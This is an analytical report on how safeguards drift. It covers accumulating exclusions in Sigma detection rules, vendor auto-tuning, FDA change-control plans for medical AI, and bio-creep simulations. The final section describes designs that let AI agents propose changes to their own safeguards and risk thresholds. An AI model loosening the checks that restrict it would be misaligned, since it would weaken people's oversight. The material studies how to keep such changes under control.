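Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, reconstructed the histories of 6,859 rules from SigmaHQ and a similar collection run by Splunk. About 56% of the rules had at least one change to their detection logic. In the Sigma collection, changes that the next revision undid lasted a median of 114.5 hours, or just under five days.

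The figure covers only changes that someone undid, so it doesn't show that the project corrects itself quickly. An exclusion that stayed in place for nine years does not affect it.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied the exclusions that stayed in place. They used the Sigma half of Long and Evans's data, which contains 8,234 revisions that changed a rule's logic between December 2016 and April 2026. For each revision, their program counts the conditions in the rule's exclusions, the values listed in those conditions, and the conditions that select events to alert on. If the exclusions grew and the selecting conditions did not, the program records an added exclusion.

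The check on selecting conditions matters because maintainers sometimes add an exclusion when they expand a rule's coverage. In one case, a maintainer extended a rule to another type of event and added an exclusion to prevent false alerts from the new part. The revised rule alerted on more than before, so the program does not count the revision as narrowing.

| Effect of the revision | Revisions | Share |
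|---|---|---|
| Added exclusions without adding coverage | 1,642 | 19.9% |
| Withdrew exclusions without adding coverage | 304 | 3.7% |
| Rewrote exclusions with no net change in number | 354 | 4.3% |
| Added coverage together with an exclusion | 73 | 0.9% |
| Left exclusions unchanged | 5,861 | 71.2% |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. Maintainers made all 1,642 additions to 524 of the 2,355 rules whose logic changed at least once.

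In 503 of the additions, or 31%, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, such as a fourth program to a list of three. This leaves the rule's structure unchanged, so a comparison of structures, such as one using Long and Evans's categories, would not show that the rule had narrowed. Long and Evans also had a language model, GPT-5, judge the purpose of each change, which could catch some of these cases.

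To check the program, Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 detected additions he could judge, he confirmed 48, a precision of 0.828. If the same share of all 1,642 detected additions is genuine, there were about 1,359, which is still 4.5 for every recorded withdrawal.

The program's estimated recall, the share of real additions it finds, is 0.911. This figure is much less certain because it depends on very few cases. Dhananjeyan checked 13 revisions from the largest group, the 5,861 with no recorded change to exclusions, and found no missed additions. A sample of 13 can't rule out an error rate of about 20%, which would mean about 1,200 missed additions and a recall of only about 50%. Such errors would make the program undercount additions, so they would not undermine the finding that exclusions accumulate.

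The labelling has other weaknesses. Dhananjeyan was the only rater and had already refined the program after seeing its results. He also could not decide on 27 of the 120 revisions, which suggests that a reviewer who sees only the change will often struggle to tell whether it narrows a rule.

### How long exclusions last

People have had more time to remove older exclusions than recent ones, so a simple count of removals would be misleading. Dhananjeyan and U used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when they have followed some patients for longer than others.

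In an invented example, maintainers remove 10 of 100 exclusions in the first year, so 90% remain. Of those 90, 40 are only a year old and have no second-year data yet. Maintainers remove 2 of the other 50 in their second year, so 96% of that group remain. The estimated share of exclusions that last two years is 96% of 90%, or about 86%.

| Time since maintainers added the exclusion | Estimated share still in force |
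|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

The estimates come from 1,584 additions, 203 of which maintainers later reversed. Dhananjeyan and U left out 58 others whose duration they could not measure. Even if maintainers had reversed all 58 immediately, about 84% of all additions would have lasted three years.

The true figure may be higher than 86.7%. The program records a removal whenever the number of exclusions in a rule falls back to its earlier level, even if the maintainer withdrew a different exclusion or only rewrote one. In one rule with 27 exclusions, 24 were still in force and the other three had only changed spelling.

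Dhananjeyan and U also tested whether maintainers paid more attention to exclusions where a miss would matter more. Sigma rules carry labels from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques from the research organisation MITRE. Of the 329 techniques in the collection, 84 had only one rule, which leaves no other rule in the collection to detect the technique if that one misses it.

Maintainers had removed 8 of the 71 exclusions on rules with no backup (11%) and 175 of the 1,268 on rules with some backup (14%). If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time (p = 0.49).

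Dhananjeyan and U conclude that persistence is independent of whether a rule is the only one for its technique. That is too strong, because with 8 removals, the true rate for these rules could plausibly be from about 6% to 21%, and they could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The labels are also self-reported and sometimes wrong, and an organisation may have other tools that cover the same technique. Still, the result gives no sign that maintainers prioritised the riskiest exclusions.

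### Whether the rules drifted

Exclusions accumulated through small steps. The average number of net exclusions added per rule in use rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the increase. Initial tuning does not explain it either, since 56% of additions were to rules more than a year old.

The individual steps also seem to have been reasonable responses to noise. Dhananjeyan and U matched 1,203 additions of exclusions with the maintainers' short change notes. About 31% of those notes mentioned a reason such as a false positive or legitimate activity, compared with 3% of the notes on revisions that neither added nor withdrew exclusions. Human approval of each change did not stop the exclusions from accumulating.

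Old exclusions don't necessarily make a rule worse. If a backup program behaves like an attacker every night, a rule should probably still ignore it in three years. An exclusion can last because nobody checked it or because it is correct, and the revision history doesn't show which. Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge that they can identify exclusions that are broad and old but can't tell which are wrong, because that depends on the computers where the rules run, which they did not observe.

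The 5.4-to-1 ratio also leaves out much of what maintainers do. A maintainer can widen a rule by adding to the events it selects, which the program records as no change to exclusions. A rule could therefore gain ten exclusions and still catch more attacks than when it was new. In Long and Evans's labels for the Sigma rules, 3,289 revisions expanded coverage and 2,401 reduced false positives. These counts don't measure the size of each change, but they make it hard to accept Dhananjeyan and U's broader conclusion that detection rules narrow over time.

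One of their own examples is similarly ambiguous. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded entire program folders from a rule and added a comment asking users to replace the folders with the specific applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later. Some users may have done this in their own copies, which the public history would not show. Anyone who installed the rule without reading the comment still has the broad exclusion.

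*The Exclusion Ratchet* is a preprint about one public collection, and a company's private rules may behave differently. A company knows which software it runs and can investigate its own incidents, so it has a better chance of finding bad exclusions, but it may also add its own. In ASGARD, a product that runs Sigma rules, local filters are applied on top of the public rule and remain in place when the rule updates, according to the manual's *Sigma* page. A later correction to the public rule would not change them.

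### Why exclusions stay

A maintainer with a noisy rule has few alternatives to an exclusion. They usually can't remove the harmless software that triggers the rule from other people's computers. Rewriting the rule takes time, and the log record may contain nothing that distinguishes the harmless case from an attack. Lowering the alert's severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes all its coverage. An exclusion takes a few lines and solves the immediate problem.

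Removing an exclusion is harder than adding one. Someone has to find out why it exists, whether the original problem still occurs and whether anything now depends on it. Nobody is likely to start that work, because people usually review a rule in response to its alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt its own review. Dhananjeyan and U therefore argue that nobody is responsible for removing exclusions, even though someone is responsible for adding them.

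The researchers suggest that people reconsider an exclusion only while they remember it, which would explain why about 76% of removals happened within a year. They did not interview the maintainers to confirm this, and the same pattern would appear if maintainers fixed their mistakes quickly and the remaining exclusions were correct.

Long and Evans's timing data fit the idea that false alarms prompt much of the work of revising rules. In the Sigma rules, the median gap between consecutive false-alarm fixes with no expansion of coverage in between was 32 days. The equivalent gap between expansions of coverage was 125 days.

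### Which exclusions to review first

Maintainers can't realistically review every exclusion. Dhananjeyan and U propose ranking exclusions by how much each one covers and whether an attacker could meet its condition without first gaining privileged access to the computer. A reviewer can judge both from the text of the rule. The table shows how these two criteria divide 5,336 values that refer to file locations. The remaining 5.5% did not fit any of the four groups.

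| | Attacker needs no privileged access | Attacker needs privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Broad exclusion | 12.3% (review first) | 13.3% |
| Narrow exclusion | 50.5% | 18.4% (leave alone) |

The first group contains 657 values. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 110 hours, compared with nearly 890 hours for the full set. A reviewer can tighten an exclusion instead of removing it. In one revision, a maintainer removed two of five loosely written exclusions and replaced the other three with more precise ones.

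Neither property measures how much harm a miss would do. A team could account for this by starting with serious attacks that no other rule covers. Sixty-three of the exclusions still in force were on the only rule for a technique, and one person could review them in under two days. The team could repeat the ranking every year or after a major change to its software.

Dhananjeyan and U also suggest giving every exclusion an expiry or review date, much as a shelved alarm in a process plant returns automatically. If the false alarms come back, someone has to decide again, using current evidence, whether to exclude them. But if all 1,381 surviving additions were reviewed once a year, maintainers would face five or six every working day and might start renewing them out of habit.

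As with a loosened threshold, a company can test an exclusion by running a copy of the rule that lacks the exclusion and sends no alerts, then reviewing a sample of the events that only the copy flags. If the copy flags nothing extra for months, the exclusion may no longer be preventing any false alarms, and removing it would do little harm.

Dhananjeyan and U recommend telling approvers, before they accept an exclusion, whether the rule is the only one that covers its attack technique. They also recommend requiring a specific argument for any broad exclusion whose conditions an attacker could easily meet.

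### Software that proposes exclusions

Microsoft Sentinel, a product that collects security logs and runs detection rules on them, can now propose exclusions to those rules. A preview feature called detection tuning uses machine learning to look for entities, such as user accounts or network addresses, that often appear in incidents analysts have closed as false positives. It lists them beside the rule, and a user excludes one by clicking the plus sign next to it. Nothing changes without that click, so this is an approval gate, but Microsoft does not mention a second approver in its instructions.

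In an example from Microsoft, a rule produced seven incidents in 14 days. Analysts labelled five as real and two as false. The software recommended excluding one address, which the organisation used to scan its own network. The exclusion seems sensible, but an approver should check whether any of the five real incidents involved that address, and what would happen if an attacker took over the machine that uses it.

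Sentinel also suggests which entities to exclude when an analyst creates an exception from an incident. Microsoft says the analyst can keep these suggestions or change them, for example by extending an exception from one IP address to a whole subnet. A single approval can therefore cover far more than Sentinel proposed.

The tuning feature could make exclusions accumulate faster, because it recommends adding them but not removing them. It also learns only from the rule's own incidents, so it gets no new evidence about an address once a user excludes that address.

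Organisations can add a stricter gate themselves. Practical 365's *Managing exclusions for Microsoft security solutions* describes sending every Sentinel change through a deployment pipeline, software that can require several approvals and record each change. But teams then have to give up some of the built-in exclusion features in Microsoft's other security products.

Microsoft Defender XDR, a related product, has moved in the opposite direction. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) announced 12 rules that handle low-priority email alerts automatically. Customers could review the rules from 25 January, and the rules took effect on 5 February for everyone who had not opted out. Later in February, Microsoft (2026) added six rules for alerts from computers and other devices, with a ten-day review period. In a further notice, Microsoft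 (2026) said that alerts about possible leaks of sensitive data will no longer appear in Defender's incident queue by default from 12 October.

These changes are milder than an exclusion in a detection rule, because Defender investigates some of the email alerts automatically and returns them to the queue if they need attention, and the data-leak alerts remain searchable and visible in another Microsoft product. But the changes take effect even if no administrator reads the notice, so the opt-out period is not an approval gate. A customer that wants a gate can disable each new rule during the review period and enable it only after someone has checked which alerts it would have removed.

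## Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The maintainers of SigmaHQ's security rules approved exclusions one at a time, and nobody approved the total. Under US regulation of medical AI, a manufacturer can instead ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a plan for future changes, then make those changes without going back to the agency for each one. Each new version has to pass tests set out in the plan, so statistical tests replace much of the review that engineers, nurses and maintainers do elsewhere. But changes that each pass their tests can also add up to threshold drift.

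Without a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is a heavy burden for software that its maker could retrain every month. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA authorise such plans. The FDA issued its current advice for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. It replaced the December 2024 edition. The FDA Group, a private consultancy, reports that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy from the new edition. Both editions recommend the same three parts for a plan.

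### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it. The 2024 edition recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data from the same kind of patients, or accepting images from another make of camera. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device, whether software or people will apply the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

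The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make those changes, from collecting data and retraining the model to evaluating the result and delivering the update. The manufacturer keeps the test data away from the people developing the model and sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the version.

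The third part, the impact assessment, compares the device after each change with the unchanged device and sets out the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. None of the approvers in the IT, hospital or security cases had to consider the combined effect of future changes.

A plan is like an approved range, except that the FDA approves a test as well as a set of limits. The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The manufacturer also can't relax the plan on its own, because changing it generally requires a new submission.

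Under the plan, the agency no longer approves each change, but the manufacturer still does. US quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve design changes and to document those approvals. The person who approves a change works for the company that wants to release it, a conflict of interest similar to the one in U.S. Bank's tuning committee.

A manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable after an equipment fault. But a team that looks hard for faults after every failure, and never after a success, gives a bad update several chances to pass.

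### Fewer false alarms from a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor. An AI model looks for patterns that occur when a patient starts to become unstable, and an alarm sounds when it finds one.

The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its authorised plan requires a statistically significant reduction, and sensitivity must not fall more than a set amount below the original device's. This amount, called a non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss that the people who set it will accept in exchange for some other benefit.

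The FDA writes the baseline and the margin as letters, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 points, which puts the lowest acceptable sensitivity at 88%. The retrained version detects 895 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.5%. That looks safe, but with 1,000 episodes the 95% confidence range reaches down to 87.6%, so the version fails. If it had detected 1,790 of 2,000 episodes, also 89.5%, the range would reach down only to 88.2%, and it would pass. (This treats the original's 90% as exact. A real test would run both versions on the same episodes.)

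If the version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and documents the change. It does not need a new submission.

Unlike most of the evidence that approvers see in the other cases, the data for this test include episodes for which the software raised no alarm, so the manufacturer can count misses directly. But someone has to decide which patients were really unstable, and that judgment can be wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in this reference standard tend to coincide with the device's errors. If both miss the same kind of patient, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

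The example also sets no minimum for the reduction in false alarms. "Statistically significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and with enough data a reduction of 1% would qualify. If hospitals using the device see 5,000 episodes a year, a 2-point loss of sensitivity means 100 more missed episodes a year. A sensible plan would set a minimum reduction in false alarms large enough to justify those misses.

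In the FDA's example of a change outside the plan, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed. But the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer must submit a new application because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

The new version is no worse than the old one at the original task and may be much more useful, but the FDA still has good reason to review it. A doctor can examine a patient to check whether they are unstable now, but can't check a warning about the next few hours in the same way. Nobody has tested how often such warnings are right, and a wrong one might lead to treatment that the patient never needed.

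A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer tests it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the change, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it probably needs a new submission even if the results are good.

### Automatic updates, labels and rollback

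A manual update needs a person to act, review or decide in at least one step, while an automatic update is put into use by software alone. The FDA will consider plans for either, but describes automatic updates as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what these updates can change. If no person looks at a new version before patients depend on it, the plan and its tests are the only gate, and a mistake in the tests can affect every later update.

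Updates can also be global, with every hospital getting the same version, or local. Local updates can suit a hospital's patients better but are harder to test. A hospital with 100 episodes a year could estimate a sensitivity of 90% only to within about 6 points either way, and would need 20 years to collect the 2,000 episodes in the worked example. A plan for local updates therefore needs a wider margin, data from similar hospitals or a very slow schedule.

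The hospital may have no say in whether it gets an update. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or opt out of it, but does not recommend that manufacturers offer either option. A nurse who changes an alarm limit at the bedside knows that it has changed, whereas users of an AI device depend on its labelling to learn of a change. The FDA recommends that labels state that the device has an authorised plan and, once updates begin, describe the changes made, the device's current performance and the data behind them. Labels should not describe planned changes that the available version doesn't yet include.

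The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release. It asks how they will track adverse events for each version, detect a decline in performance for particular patient groups, and record misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. It also asks whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update.

A single hospital may be unable to tell that an update needs rolling back. Suppose an update cuts sensitivity from 90% to 85%. A hospital with 100 episodes a year would expect 15 misses instead of 10, which could easily be bad luck. Twenty such hospitals together would expect 300 instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be chance. The manufacturer can see this only if it collects data on misses from all of them and they run the same version. Local updates would make the comparison much harder.

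The old version is not always safe either. If the hospital's sensors or mix of patients have changed, a version that worked well two years ago may now be worse than the faulty update. A manufacturer can guard against this by continuing to run the old version silently on current data.

### The European rule

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

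The Act takes the same approach as the US but gives less detail about the evidence. It does not require the FDA's three-part structure or a comparison of each version with the original. For many medical devices, the reviewer would be a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to assess products. The EU's medical device law has its own rules on changes, so a change that is exempt under the AI Act may still need approval.

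The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, gives manufacturers some time to prepare by moving the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act puts medical devices that need an outside assessment in this category.

### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority margin limits the loss from one update. What it does over many updates depends on which version the manufacturer uses for comparison.

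Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 95% and the margin allows a loss of one percentage point. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one, ten approved updates can lower sensitivity to 85%, tripling missed episodes from 5% to 15%. If the manufacturer compares each version with the original, no approved version can fall below 94%, however many updates there are.

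Comparing each new version only with the original, however, does not protect improvements. If one update raises sensitivity to 97%, the next could lower it to 94% and still pass. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version. This is better than either comparison alone, but sensitivity can still fall gradually back to the minimum, as the table shows.

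| Version | Sensitivity | At most 1 point below the last version? | At most 1 point below the original? | At most 1 point below every earlier version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 97% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 96% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update 3 | 95% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 94% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Update 5 | 93% | Yes | No | No |

The FDA's two comparisons would stop this device at update 5. A comparison with every earlier approved version would stop it at update 3 and preserve most of the improvement.

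The baseline for comparison can also change. When a manufacturer later makes a submission for a modified device, it includes a new plan, and the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made properly under the old one. If the new plan treated a version at 94% as the original, a one-point margin would allow a later version to fall to 93%. The agency would see the device's current performance, but could refuse only if a reviewer thought to compare it with that of the first version.

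US law partly addresses the same problem between competitors. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, a competitor must compare its own device with the version from before any changes made under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission, competitors may compare their devices with that version instead.

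### How chance errors add up

Even with the right comparison, a test sometimes passes a bad update by chance. A 5% error rate means that a version just bad enough to fail has a 5% chance of passing. If a manufacturer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

On average, one of the 20 updates would pass, assuming all 20 are bad. Most manufacturers should do better than that, but software is easy to change, and a company that keeps submitting versions will eventually have one pass by chance.

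A simple solution is to divide the permitted error among the tests. To keep the total chance of error at 5% or less over 20 tests, each test would need an error rate of 0.25%. Each would then need about twice as many cases as at 5% to keep an 80% chance of recognising a good update. This method also doesn't work if the manufacturer plans to update the device for as long as it is on sale, because the total number of tests is unknown.

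When developers reuse test data, they learn which kinds of change pass and may fit their models to that data. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### Bio-creep in simulation

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied both problems together in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A new drug may only have to be almost as good as an existing one, so approved drugs can get steadily worse if each new drug becomes the standard for the next.

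The researchers measured sensitivity and also specificity, which is the share of healthy cases that the software correctly leaves alone. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Under this rule, a manufacturer can still make both measures worse over successive updates. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. After two updates, both had fallen by 1.25 points.

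They compared six approval policies:

- **Fixed** never approves an update.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original version, with a 5% error rate.
- **Reset** tests each update against the last approved version, also with a 5% error rate.
- **aACP-BAC** limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **aACP-BABR** limits bad approvals in relation to proven improvements.

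The prefix stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol", since no person takes part in the decision.

BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so the count includes slow decline as well as chance errors. In the simulations, the limit was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points, with one proposal at each time point.

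To stay within the limit, aACP-BAC allocates a share of the permitted error to each proposal it tests. That share becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Dividing 0.2 evenly among 15 proposals allows each an error rate of about 1.3%. The policy compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. Because the proposal must pass every comparison in order, the policy can use the full 1.3% for each comparison without increasing the overall error rate. If the data are inconclusive, it can test the proposal again as more data arrive, adjusting for the repeated tests.

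If proposals came monthly, the limit would allow one bad approval about every six years on average. That may be tolerable for software that sorts X-rays into a queue, but is harder to accept for an intensive care alarm. The rule can enforce any limit, but people need some other way to choose it.

BABR stands for "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits this ratio over each window:

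expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected number of new benchmarks)

With a limit of 0.2 and no new benchmarks, the policy allows 0.2 bad approvals, as aACP-BAC does. With four new benchmarks, it allows up to one. A manufacturer that makes real improvements therefore gets later updates approved faster. A second ratio limits the number of false benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions.

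They ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows the average results for sensitivity, and those for specificity follow much the same pattern.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when proposals get better and worse in turn | Average sensitivity while retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
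| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first column shows bio-creep. Reset approved about nine updates over 200 time points, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Baseline and the two error-controlling policies each approved about one update, and sensitivity fell by about one point.

In the second column, proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten of decline and ten of improvement. Reset did best and Baseline did badly. Baseline approved about 42 updates, because almost anything was acceptable compared with a weak original, and so lost earlier gains. These results support the FDA's advice to use both comparisons, although no policy in the study used exactly that pair. They also show that whether comparison with the last version causes decline depends on what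 the manufacturer proposes.

The last column shows the downside of caution. When every update came from retraining on more data, Blind had the highest average sensitivity because it required no proof before an update. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to get there. During that time, patients would have had a worse device than the manufacturer could have offered.

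In another simulation, each proposal improved both measures by 4%. The error-controlling policies were again slower, with an average sensitivity of 75% to 76%, compared with 77% for Reset. Feng and colleagues write that the final versions under aACP-BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average, but their results table lists both at 80.2%. It is therefore unclear how much error control reduced performance in this simulation.

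The researchers designed some of these simulations to make the policies fail, so the results don't show how often real devices decline. Fifty runs are also too few to measure rare errors precisely. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the two policies stay within their limits as long as the patients and the data source do not change.

### When the patients change

That condition is unlikely to hold for long in a hospital. Feng and colleagues simulated what happens without it, using proposed versions that were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The aACP-BAC policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because it approved versions while they looked good and conditions then changed. The two error-controlling policies worked much better when performance varied over time but the same versions remained acceptable. The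 researchers recommend checking that acceptability is stable in this way before using either policy.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method called learning to approve (L2A) for populations that change over time. It starts with many approval policies instead of one. Some are optimistic and approve updates quickly. Others assume that most updates are unhelpful or that past results are a poor guide to the future.

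At each time point, L2A checks how well each policy would have done on the latest patient data and shifts weight towards those with smaller losses. The standard version of this technique multiplies a policy's weight by *e* to the power of −*ηL*, where *L* is its latest loss and *η* sets the speed of learning. For example, with *η* = 5, two equally weighted policies with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 would have weights of 73% and 27% after one step. If optimistic policies keep doing well, L2A approves updates faster, and if they start to fail, it becomes more cautious.

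L2A can also decline to make a prediction. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty, *δ*, which represents the burden of leaving the decision to someone else. Under Feng's assumptions, the average loss never exceeds *δ* plus a chosen margin, even if every proposed update is bad. In simulations and on real data, L2A declined more often when performance kept dropping and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

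The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Conditions may change, even in response to the software, but the average loss of any candidate model must not differ by more than a set value between the present and recent periods. A new type of sensor or an epidemic could make the difference suddenly exceed that limit. The manufacturer also needs a representative sample of patients at every time point, with the correct answer for each. Feng excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment.

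An alarm for instability can raise a similar problem. If staff respond to the alarm and the patient stays well, it may be unclear whether they prevented an emergency or answered a false alarm. The assumption that every case has a known answer then fails in the cases where the device matters most.

Software can also stay within a limit on average loss while missing many episodes of instability. Suppose one hour of monitoring in 100 contains an episode, and every wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1. Software that never raised an alarm would have an average loss of 0.01. If declining to predict counted as a loss of 0.02, that useless software would be well within the guarantee. The manufacturer can prevent this by giving misses a much higher weight. A person has to choose that weight, as with computed alarm limits in a process plant, and also the loss for declining. If the loss for declining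 is too low, the software may leave too many decisions to staff who are already busy.

### What a person adds to a sound rule

A good statistical rule has some advantages over a person approving updates one at a time. It compares each proposal with every earlier version, and it applies the same standard however many reasonable requests came before. A manager who signs off on an update after reading that it passed its test adds little to the decision.

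People contribute more when they decide what the rule should protect. The margin, the weight given to a miss and the acceptable number of bad approvals all depend on how much harm patients may bear in exchange for other benefits. The FDA can examine those choices when it reviews the plan, before the manufacturer has a finished update it wants to release. In the monitor example, a reviewer could ask why a 2-point loss is acceptable and which patients it would harm. An update could pass a test on all patients together even if sensitivity for children fell sharply.

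Someone also has to check whether the rule's assumptions still hold. The simulation in which aACP-BAC did worse than no updates shows why, since the policy could not detect that its past data had stopped being useful. A clinician may know that the hospital has opened a trauma unit or changed its definition of an emergency well before the change shows up in test results. With that information, the manufacturer can suspend automatic updates until it has new data.

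A person should be able to reject an update that passed its test, but not approve one that failed. Rejections will delay some good updates, but the limit on bad approvals should still hold. That limit no longer applies if a person can approve failed updates. The FDA's approach largely follows this principle. A manufacturer may choose not to make a change that its plan allows, but it probably needs a new submission to release one that failed the planned test.

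Feng and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of oversight. Experts would carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, and an automatic policy would handle the updates in between. The reviews are needed because the automatic policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. For the intensive care monitor, experts could compare the current version with the original on recent patients, look at emergencies that raised no alarm and decide whether the margin is still right. With monthly updates, they would do one comprehensive review for every 24 approvals.

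## AI agents that propose changes to their own safeguards

A manufacturer that updates medical AI proposes each change and tests it, but an AI agent can do both of these steps itself. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools, for example by editing files, querying a database or sending a patient referral. It can also study past alerts and propose changes to the safeguards that restrict it.

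Some safeguards score an agent before it is deployed, while others score each action and then allow it, block it or pass it to a person. OpenAI's safety overview for the GPT-6 Astra model describes an evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and monitoring of the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning. Many of these checks need a threshold, such as the risk score at which an action requires approval.

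### Who may change what

Four designs from 2026 differ in who may change these settings. *KYA* ("Know Your Agents"; Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that scores the risk of AI agents. After a serious incident, the software can propose giving more weight to the risk factors involved. Customers can make their settings stricter than the defaults but not looser, and even stricter settings normally need an operator's approval.

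*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) presents a more automated system called Antahkarana. It may tighten its own policy without human approval if the change passes automated tests, but a person must always approve loosening it.

In the clinical framework *ClinGuard*, a hospital's safety board can raise or lower a setting within its declared range. If the agent's results get worse, the software also reduces what the agent may do without approval.

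*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) describes a design for changing an autonomous robot's authority, meaning the tasks it may do and where it may do them. Confirmed signs of deterioration shrink that authority automatically. Good performance only makes the robot eligible for a review, and its authority expands if people confirm that the improvement is real.

| Design | Who may tighten | Who may loosen | Status |
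|---|---|---|---|
| KYA | An operator, or the software for settings on a pre-approved list | Platform administrators, by lowering the defaults | Public software, tested by its author |
| Antahkarana | The software, after automated tests | A person | Public software, tested by its author |
| ClinGuard | The safety board, within a declared range | The safety board, within the same range | Proof of concept, not in live care |
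| ARC-2 | The software, on confirmed evidence | An oversight body, after a review | Proposal, not yet tested |

None of the four has published results from routine use. Three make safeguards harder to loosen than to tighten. Eide and Holt give the usual reason, which is that people can reverse an unnecessary restriction but may be unable to undo the harm from giving an agent too much authority.

### One proposal through KYA's four checks

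KYA gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds points for features such as access to sensitive data, tools that can change records and a lack of human supervision, then multiplies the total when dangerous features occur together. By default, agents that score 60 or more appear in a review queue, and those that score 85 or more need explicit approval. Raising a weight or multiplier tightens the safeguard because more agents reach those scores.

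Quadri uses the example of a US regional bank whose agents process loan applications, including one that checks applicants against the US sanctions list. After another bank has an incident involving a misclassified match, an operator drafts a recommendation to raise the multiplier for sanctions data from 1.20 to 1.30. The operator signs it electronically and sends it to other KYA users who have opted in.

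1. The regional bank's software checks the signature against the keys that the bank trusts. If the signature is wrong, the software rejects the proposal, with no option to apply it anyway.
2. It checks the expiry date at the moment it stores the proposal, so a proposal that expired on the way can't get through.
3. It checks that the change is a tightening, which it is, because 1.30 is higher than 1.20.
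4. It holds the proposal until the bank's risk officer approves it.

The change raises the sanctions agent's score from 34 to 38. KYA rates any score from 30 to 59 as medium risk, so the increase would not put the agent in the review queue. Quadri adds that the threshold for flagging the agent tightens by one band, but it is unclear why a four-point increase would do that.

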